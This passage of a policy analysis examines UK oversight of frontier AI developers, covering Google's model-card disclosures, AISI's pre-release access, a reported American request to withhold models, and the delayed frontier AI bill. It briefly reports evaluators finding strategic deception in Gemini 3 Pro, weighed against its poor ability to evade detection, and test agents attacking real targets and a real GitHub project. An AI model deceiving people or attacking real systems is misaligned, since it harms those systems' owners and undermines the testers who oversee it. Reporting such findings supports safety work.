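On 2 July 2025, the technology secretary was asked in a parliamentary question what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, then a minister in his department, answered on 7 July: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." Her answer, reproduced online in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), gave no assessment. She said that AISI was in discussions with all major developers about their frameworks, and welcomed Google's "recently published framework" for its attention to deception by AI models.

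That description fits version 2.0 of the framework, which Google had published seven weeks before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark therefore answered a question about Google's conduct by praising its framework. She could not have fined Google, but she could have said that its report was late or publicly asked whether AISI had tested the model. Her department, which includes AISI, presumably knew whether it had.

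No official finding, penalty or public rebuke appears to have followed, before or after the open letter. In December 2025 the same department signed its memorandum with Google DeepMind.

On 2 January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release. The question presupposed that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). He did not say whether the premise about Gemini 3 was correct.

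Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a developer may not want rivals to know that a new model is ready for testing. It is harder to justify once the model is on sale. The government stays silent even then, so it withholds the kind of information it asked companies to provide under clause VIII and is poorly placed to criticise Google for doing the same.

### Gemini 3 Pro

Google's next major release went differently. It published a model card and safety results with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

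| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 25 March 2025 | November 2025 |
| First model card | 22 days after release | With the release |
| Length of the first card | 7 pages | 8 pages |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | 34 days after release, in a 17-page card | With the release, in the card and a separate longer report |
| Findings of outside testers | None published on weapons risks | Summarised for each area of risk |
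| Names of outside testers | Three given to TIME in August 2025 | None in the safety report; three named in December 2025 |
| AISI's access | After release | Before release, according to the parliamentary question |

The Gemini 3 Pro model card is hardly longer than the first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the extra detail is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which explains how the company modelled each threat, what it tested and why it judged the model acceptable. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber-attack challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and again passed the alert threshold. It failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates complete attacks, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

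The summaries of outside tests are a bigger improvement. Some testers found that the model saved time for technically trained people asking about chemical and biological risks, but offered untrained people little and sometimes made them less effective. Others found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google included this unflattering finding when it could have left it out, and judged that the behaviour was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was poor at avoiding detection.

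The external testing still has two weaknesses. The testers evaluated an earlier version of the model, which Google describes as similar to the final one, and the report identifies them only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell whether AISI was among them. A writer on the blog thezvi credited Google with publishing the results on time but was disappointed that the testers were still anonymous. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3, having named the same three firms to TIME in August. Google may therefore have improved its disclosure between the two models more than its choice of testers.

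In February 2026, Google also published a card for the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Bankston had worried in April 2025 that publishing a full report "once per model family" might leave later variants without safety results of their own. Google's separate card for a second Gemini 3 model partly addresses that concern.

### Why Google's reporting improved

Some of the improvement may have followed from Google's existing plans. The company had promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities in the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had told TechCrunch that a card would accompany a full product launch. Google offered Gemini 3 Pro through its chatbot app, its cloud service and the AI Mode of its search engine, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). It would have struggled to call that release an experiment, so it might have published a card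 on the first day under its old rule, without further pressure.

Public criticism is the best explanation for what Google disclosed during 2025. Google first mentioned outside testers 11 days after Fortune reported Bankston's complaint. It had left a question about AISI's role unanswered since April, then disclosed that role in August, when TIME was reporting on the open letter. The letter's influence on the Gemini 3 report is less clear. The letter's most specific demand was that Google name the agencies and testers for each model and give the dates of their tests, and the report does neither.

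European law fits the content of the new documents better. The EU's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, between the two releases. In the Gemini 3 report, Google refers to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", and systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The new card also covers how Google distributes the model, whether users need particular hardware or software, and which uses it prohibits. The Act requires developers to document much the same things. Google says it added the information to help developers who build on the model. Both explanations could be true, but a duty to document a model for regulators and customers does not by itself explain why Google published so much of that documentation.

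The evidence that British policy led to the better reporting is weaker. The parliamentarians could cite the Seoul commitments in their letter, which would otherwise have been a general complaint. But reporters relied just as much on Google's promises to the White House and the G7, and the British government applied no visible pressure. Other Seoul signatories did no better in 2025. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was also short. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had concerns about other companies too and chose Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind's London headquarters exposed Google to more criticism from British politicians but did not prevent the late safety report.

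British policy probably mattered most for AISI's early access to Gemini 3, if the parliamentary question was correct that AISI had it. Google had no obvious reason under European law to show a model to a British institute, and the parliamentarians had asked it to disclose government testing, not to allow more of it. But DeepMind had been giving AISI early access before Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this would be a return to an earlier practice.

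Google's internal launch requirements for the two models, with the date and reason for each change, would largely show why its safety reporting improved. If Google decided before March 2025 that finished products must have a safety report on the day of release, the improvement was part of an existing plan. A change made that summer would suggest EU influence if Google's stated reason was the AI Act, or British influence if it was the letter, AISI or a minister. The British government already has the evidence on access, in AISI's correspondence with Google about when AISI would receive each model.

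## The American request to withhold models from British testers

Developers decide when AISI receives their models, but in autumn 2026 the American government also began to influence the timing. Anthropic released a model in September without letting AISI test it. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and British ministers lobbied to restore access. For once, the two governments wanted different things from the same companies, so the episode is a fairly good test of how much influence a British request has.

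### From Mythos 5.1 to Gemini 4 Argon

The American government had shown in June that it could cut foreigners off from a model. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its newest models. The order covered even foreign employees inside the United States, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, as Chatham House reported in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

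In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that lets the American government review frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework or the list of "trusted partners" who would get early access.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but only to approved American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a Commons committee that month. He added that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government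 review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*), and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest.

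| Model | First release | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to American organisations | None before release, and no public record of any since |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not public |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to selected cyber defenders | Tests under way by 12 October; starting date not public |

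### What named people have confirmed

Three parts of the story are well established. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was for American organisations, de Zoete confirmed that AISI did not have it, and Narayan confirmed the tests of Argon.

The reports of the American request come from unnamed sources. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. The request very probably happened, because the sources include officials of two governments with different interests, and neither the White House nor the companies appear to have denied the report. The request's date and exact wording are not public.

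It is less certain that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, since the company gave no reason. It wrote in its announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the US government had a say in access. Some British officials suspected an American request about two weeks before Politico reported one, but could not confirm it, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

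American policy is the more likely reason that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, though Anthropic could also have been worried about AISI's own security after agents in AISI's tests attacked real targets in July. Anthropic withheld the model from every organisation outside the United States, and OpenAI gave AISI Astra despite having the same reason to worry.

News of the reversal also first came from a newspaper. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Narayan's speech supports the report, though he chose his words carefully. He said that Britain had worked with Washington "to retain access". The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

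Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, because AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September. For OpenAI, it may have been much shorter, because the company is not known to have withheld any model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

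By December there was good evidence that AISI had regained access to OpenAI's models, but only weak evidence that it had regained access to Anthropic's. On 1 December AISI published cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, run with the models' safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI was cooperating closely by allowing this, although the results do not show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. AISI planned further tests with other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

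AISI and Anthropic had also published joint work on the older Mythos 5 on 23 October (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The two were evidently still working together, but nothing public shows that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, the model that started the dispute.

### Whether the request covered Google

The reports of the request name only OpenAI and Anthropic. But Stan quotes the official who spoke to Politico defending it on the grounds that the developers were American and that Washington applied the same policy to every new frontier model. Both reasons apply equally to Google.

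Google had joined the August framework and was using the American government's voluntary process for Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google would release the model more widely only after testing it with American agencies and a small group of trusted partners (Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*).

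One report indicates that Google's models were affected. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph as saying that Washington had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which implies that Washington had interrupted access to DeepMind's models. But this is a secondhand summary, and a journalist listing the leading laboratories could easily have added DeepMind by mistake. The policy of American review first probably applied to Google too, but whether Google received the same request is unknown.

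The official's claim about "every new frontier model" may be consistent with AISI's early access to Astra, although the two appear to conflict. American agencies may have finished testing Astra before AISI received it, in which case the policy set the order of testing and did not exclude AISI. Outsiders cannot check this because the framework is unpublished. Advocacy groups had asked President Trump on 9 September to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

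### Two governments, one company

The clearest result was at Anthropic, which in April had made AISI the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, but withheld a successor five months later. Because the same company made both decisions about the same family of models, a general dislike of outside testing is a poor explanation. The most obvious change between the two decisions was in American policy. AISI's relationship with Anthropic was as close as any it had, but it did not secure access to the successor.

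The two governments, however, did not have equal leverage over Anthropic. Britain offered useful tests and goodwill, while the American government had forced the company to switch off two models only three months before. A request from the White House therefore carried a threat, whether or not anyone stated it. Anthropic could have valued AISI's tests highly and still decided that they were not worth risking another export order.

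British requests therefore seem to work when compliance is a small burden for the company and its home government doesn't object. This limits the policy, but voluntary access still has some effect, because when AISI has a model, it can find weaknesses that the developer then fixes.

The British government says the relationship held. In September its spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with Washington and with both companies. In October Narayan pointed to tests of the latest models and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying. On this view, voluntary arrangements proved resilient, and Britain used friendly relations to regain access to models that it could not have regained by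 threatening American companies.

This argument has some merit. The reported ban lasted only weeks, and by December AISI was testing OpenAI's strongest models, which it may never have stopped doing. A minister with worse relations in Washington might have waited much longer for the ban to end.

But the diplomacy did not oblige companies to share their models. According to The Business Times, developers could now share them with AISI without running afoul of the Trump administration. It is also unclear whether the diplomacy caused this change, because the accounts of why Washington gave way come from the British side. American agencies may simply have finished their reviews.

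Asked how long the access would last, Narayan replied that a country dependent on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Officials evidently did not regard the arrangement as secure even while it was working. In August, before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access.

### Did London help with Argon?

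Argon was the only model Narayan named on 12 October, which could suggest that DeepMind was quicker to cooperate than its American rivals. DeepMind's memorandum with the government, signed ten months earlier, promised AISI priority access. AISI was running "rigorous evaluations" of Argon the day after the Telegraph reported the reversal. Such tests take some preparation, so AISI may have received the model while the American request was still in force.

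Other explanations are at least as plausible. Argon was the newest major model, and a minister announcing access to "the latest generation" would naturally mention it. American officials may have told British officials of the decision days before the Telegraph found out. Google had also put Argon through the American process first, as the White House wanted, and had given it to outside cyber defenders by 30 September.

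The date AISI received Argon would be strong evidence either way. If AISI received it before Washington relented, while OpenAI and Anthropic were withholding comparable models, DeepMind's London headquarters would be a plausible reason for the difference. If AISI received it afterwards, Google behaved like any other American company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons risks, cyber-attacks and manipulation, but an account of outside testing would not settle the question without dates.

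For now there is no good evidence that DeepMind's London headquarters made a difference. The official's reason for the policy was that the companies are American, and DeepMind counts as American because of its ownership, wherever its researchers work.

### What a British statute could reach

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give AISI the power to demand a model. If Parliament had passed a law before September 2026 requiring developers to give AISI their most capable models for testing, AISI might have received Mythos 5.1, depending on what the law tied the duty to.

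Parliament can pass a law that applies to companies abroad, but British officials cannot enforce it there. They cannot search a data centre in California, and American courts rarely enforce another country's regulatory penalties. A practical law would therefore tie the duty to allow testing to something in Britain, most obviously the right to sell a model to British customers. A developer that refused to let AISI test a model could not offer it in the UK, or would pay a fine from its British revenue.

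This would work reasonably well for a product such as Claude or Gemini that its maker wants to sell everywhere. It would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. Parliament could go further and make a company's whole British business conditional on access to all its models, including those it sells only at home. Anthropic would then have had to choose between keeping its British customers and complying with the White House, and after what happened in June it is hard to be confident that Anthropic would have chosen the customers.

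The effect of a British legal duty to give testers access would also depend on whether the United States made a request or issued an order. In September Anthropic faced a request, which it could lawfully have refused, and a British duty would have given it a respectable reason to do so. In June it faced an order under export-control powers, which barred access by any foreign person or any entity outside the United States, according to the America First Policy Institute. If Anthropic had obeyed a British statute then, it would have broken American law. AISI could not have avoided the problem by sending its staff to San Francisco, because the order also applied to foreigners in the United States.

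A statute would probably be more effective with Google, because it has a large workforce and business in London, and a court can order people within its jurisdiction to hand over what they control. DeepMind's researchers there presumably work with Gemini every day, even though Google trains it elsewhere. The London headquarters seems to have made little difference while Britain could only request access, but it might matter more if the law required Google to provide it.

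Those researchers also give Washington a reason for restraint. If the Department of Commerce applied an order like its June one to Gemini, many of DeepMind's London staff would lose access to the model they help to build. That would hurt both Google and the United States, but the department showed that it will accept this kind of harm when its June order locked out foreign employees at Anthropic.

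Narayan promised in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but also said that no single country could address these challenges alone (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Both statements are right about access to models held in the United States. A British law could have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse a request from the White House, but it could not have protected the company from an American order.

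## The frontier AI bill promised in 2024

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced a bill by September 2026. If they had kept the promise, Anthropic might have faced a British legal duty that month as well as an American request. Companies may still have behaved differently because they expected a bill, and they may also have helped to delay it.

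### How the promise slipped

Before the election, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC that his party would move "from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Developers would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. The manifesto was less detailed, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

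By September 2024 the new government was drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) summarises press reports that the bill would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. Neither measure clearly included Kyle's demand for all the test data.

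The plan looked smaller still by November, when Hersey (2024) reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* that developers might continue to submit models under a voluntary agreement even after the bill had put AISI on a statutory footing. AISI would then have had no legal right to access the models.

On 8 July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told an MP who had asked about mandatory testing that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to meet its manifesto commitment (Parallel Parliament). Less than four months later, her successor, Kanishka Narayan, answered a similar question by describing AISI's voluntary work with developers, which had covered more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament). On 29 October the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence that the government had reportedly postponed its consultation on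 the bill until the new year (UK Parliament). In December a Labour contributor to LabourList blamed "competing priorities" for the delay.

The government did not introduce the bill in the new year either. When an MP asked on 20 May 2026 whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, the minister mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy", according to Westminster Brief. Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the bill under him by September. The government had also rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off a model in an emergency.

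Alex Sobel, the Labour backbencher who chairs the human rights committee, did introduce a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by its ability to cause serious damage to the security of the UK. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, which Sobel's did not have.

### Why ministers waited

The government's oldest reason comes from the 2023 white paper. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, defends "a context-based approach", in which regulators who understand a sector oversee the use of AI in it. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, quotes her and accepts that this works for some problems. He also wants safety requirements for the underlying models, including compulsory tests before release, and thinks most of these requirements could come from the Seoul commitments. Ministers have never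 really answered this argument, though they conceded in February 2024 that regulating AI by its use might leave the developers of general-purpose models unaccountable.

Narayan argued that voluntary access worked. In August 2026 he told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Ministers would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within weeks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The government responded with diplomacy, so either it did not think its condition for legislating had been met or it was never firmly committed to that condition.

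At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan argued that a law was unnecessary. He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

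John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the material's owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan was also describing only what companies can train in Britain, while the models that worry Parliament come from elsewhere and reach British users over the internet. Copyright law offers little help against such models. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

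Ministers also wanted to stay close to Washington. In September more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed a Finnish declaration calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release, but Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former minister under Starmer, urged Burnham to sign it. To explain the government's reluctance, Jones wrote that it would want to stay "in lock step" with Washington partly because Britain has special access to American models through AISI, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Burnham said he wanted to assure President Trump that Britain would look for a "sweet spot" between alarm and complacency.

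If Jones is right, voluntary access has become a reason not to make access compulsory. He had recently been a member of the government, so he is a better witness than most, but he was explaining its attitude to a declaration, not to the bill.

There were also respectable technical reasons for delay. The Tony Blair Institute advised the government in 2024 not to rush, because nobody agreed on which risks were most pressing or how best to test for them, and because some of the Seoul commitments would be hard to turn into law. It judged that the frontier systems of the day posed limited cyber and biological risks. The cyber part of that judgement no longer holds for frontier systems, given what AISI found when it tested Mythos Preview. The institute wanted the government to use the time to get the details right and to publish a timetable for any later bill.

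### Whether companies behaved differently while they expected a law

Labour's 2024 promise to legislate did not depend on how companies behaved, so they could not expect to prevent a law by cooperating with the government. A developer that had given AISI every model it made would still have faced binding rules, and could at best have hoped for milder ones. In August 2026, Narayan gave companies a stronger reason to cooperate by linking legislation to the failure of the voluntary arrangements.

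The bill was most credible from July 2024 until about the middle of 2025. Some of what companies did in those months is consistent with a reaction to the bill but has better explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI test new models before release in late 2024, but AISI ran those tests jointly with its American counterpart. Nine companies published their first safety frameworks by March 2025, for which the Seoul commitments had set a deadline.

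Google's conduct counts against the idea that labs tried to look responsible to avoid strict legislation. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and without first showing the model to AISI, while ministers were still promising a law that might cover both. Publishing the card on time and giving AISI early access would have been an easy way to look responsible. Google may have judged that the bill was far off, or that one late model card would not affect it.

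Cooperation continued as the prospect of a bill faded. OpenAI has given AISI closer access in 2026 than in 2024. In February 2026, when a British law looked unlikely, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the reported reason was competition, and the company also had American rivals and regulators to consider.

The plan to turn voluntary commitments into law may have given companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who expects a safety framework to become enforceable will probably prefer "may" to "will" and avoid numbers. Google's framework has plenty of such wording, but vague language is common in corporate policies, and no published document links Google's wording to the British bill.

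The prospect of the bill probably somewhat influenced how companies dealt with officials in 2024, since any company pays attention to a government that is writing rules for it, but no one can trace a release or safeguard to the promised bill. A draft framework with a lawyer's comments about the coming legislation would be good evidence of an effect, whether the comments asked for stricter or looser wording, but no such document is public.

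### Lobbying, meetings and changes of employer

According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *large language models and generative ai house of lords report*, a House of Lords committee advised ministers early in 2024 to guard against regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it deals with. The committee also advised them to be more transparent about how the technology department and AISI worked.

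Two people who have worked for both government and the AI industry attract most of the suspicion. One is Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who wrote the government's 2025 plan for AI. By September 2026 he had taken what Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called "a global lobbying role" with Anthropic. He still intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government had assessed it and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

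The questions about ARIA are fair, but Clifford's move came too late to explain the missing bill. Ministers had been letting the bill slip for well over a year before the appointment caused concern. Advisers in other industries do go easy on companies that might hire them later, but showing that Clifford did so would take evidence of the advice he gave while the bill was being drafted, and none is public.

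The other is Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. He was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, so he left government when Labour took office and had no part in Labour's decisions about the bill. He does know how Whitehall works, and he sits in the House of Lords, which can amend and vote on legislation that affects his employer. But he has publicly argued for binding rules, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the suspicion were correct.

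Other companies did lobby openly for the existing approach. In February 2026 Rob Sherman of Meta told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK's strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. He and a Microsoft executive asked for more consistent standards between countries. Sherman added that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. A British rule about how to build a model could therefore affect the version Meta offers everywhere, so the company has a strong interest in what any one country requires.

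The dates of the government's agreements with developers also raise the suspicion that it delayed the bill to please them. OpenAI signed its memorandum in July 2025, the month in which Clark repeated the promise of a law, and Google DeepMind signed in December, when the bill was overdue. Ministers wanted AI investment throughout this period, so they had a reason not to annoy the companies that might provide it. But the timing alone doesn't prove this, because ministers who had lost interest in the bill for another reason, such as a crowded parliamentary timetable, would have signed the same agreements.

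Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis on 28 November 2026, two days before a major statement on AI. He asked both what governments should do, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Amodei had published an essay that month proposing principles for AI legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

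Burnham's statement also called for independent experts to check developers' work. A Commons committee had recommended the same thing twelve days before, and attendees at the Bletchley summit had discussed it in 2023, so he may not have taken the idea from Amodei. Even if Anthropic influenced him, he stopped well short of what it was asking for. He did not take up Amodei's suggestion of managing the pace, and Downing Street's account of the statement does not mention a law on frontier AI.

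### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned all four companies with London offices on the same afternoon. It had sent them ten questions in September, covering compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives should be personally liable for the releases they approve. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. Critics of the industry, including former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke first, followed by the companies and then the officials in charge of AI policy.

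Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that the companies disagreed about whether Britain needed a law. Booth-Smith said the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious. He thought some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that voluntary commitments were a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models.

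The committee asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework. He replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Sherman, of Meta, was pleased that Britain already had sector regulators and did not have to start from scratch.

Larter did not oppose a law, and a law can include technical standards. Still, two companies with only offices in the UK endorsed binding rules there, while Larter, whose laboratory has its headquarters in the country, passed up an easy chance to do so. Google may dislike regulation more than the other two companies do. It may also have more to lose from a British law because it employs many people in London.

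Support from OpenAI and Anthropic should also carry somewhat less weight. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* pointed out that a rich company can afford expensive compulsory tests much more easily than a smaller competitor can. A company also gives up little by favouring a law that the government is not proposing. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national rules in September, so its support was not a concession to the committee.

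The two companies did go further when the committee asked what they would do if AISI or the security services warned them about a model. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could pause the model's training or release, or not release it at all. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*).

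If they meant it, AISI has more influence over releases than its legal position suggests. But the companies would decide what counts as convincing, and both witnesses warned that they do not always control a model once another firm is hosting it. The promise is also untested, because AISI has never publicly asked a developer to stop a release. Duff Gordon's example of restraint was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had decided not to release. He credited OpenAI's own findings, saying "We found it didn't refuse enough," according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*.

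The officials then described how little they could do if a company refused. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute could not stop a company from publishing a model, even if AISI considered it dangerous. He explained that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models. The committee asked Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which by then oversaw AISI, whether the whole regime was voluntary. She said that it was for the moment.

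Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, told Wired that he had wanted the session to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. He had evidently made up his mind beforehand, so his summary of the day needs to be read with some care. This does not affect the answers from de Zoete and Little, who were describing their own legal powers and had no motive to understate them. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne also said that senior officials had admitted that ministers were still undecided about how and when to act. Narayan (2026) had likewise written to him on 23 September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

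### *Guardrails for growth*

Five weeks later the committee published its report. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The committee, seven of whose eleven members are Labour MPs, was asking a Labour government for roughly what the party had promised in 2024.

The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, summarised the gaps and the committee's recommendations, which match up roughly as follows.

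| Gap | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers decide what risks society should accept, using AISI's evidence |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | The regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
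| No compulsory safety assessment before release | Developers must substantiate their claims, and reassess after any material change |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | A legal duty to report |
| No power to stop unsafe development or release | The regulator can delay or prohibit a release, or suspend a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The power to prohibit a release, and cooperation with other countries on high-risk ones |
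| Inadequate liability and redress | Clearer responsibility along the supply chain, routes to redress and suitable criminal offences |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting concerns |

Most irreversible releases involve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copied a model's files, a regulator cannot recall them the way it can order a company to switch off a chatbot.

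The evidence for the gap in model access is strong. De Zoete and Little had confirmed the legal position in person, and Anthropic had recently demonstrated it by leaving AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. The committee heard that independent evaluators outside government have no guaranteed access either. Developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and each decides whether its own system meets them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking up. They had left over safety and may be harsher than colleagues who stayed, though those colleagues would be subject to the same contracts.

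The bill's effect on AISI is harder to predict. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should not become a regulator, because developers trust it as an independent technical body and would be less open with an enforcer. The committee's separate regulator is a sensible answer to that concern. AISI would supply evidence, ministers would set the limits and the regulator would enforce them. But a developer would know that AISI's findings might reach an agency that could block its product, and might volunteer less as a result. Compulsory access would partly make up for this by requiring the developer to provide the model, but a law cannot easily compel the informal help that a company's engineers give testers.

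The committee also wanted ministers to pursue international rules, and gave them three months to publish objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. It said that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### The Cyber Bill and Burnham's statement

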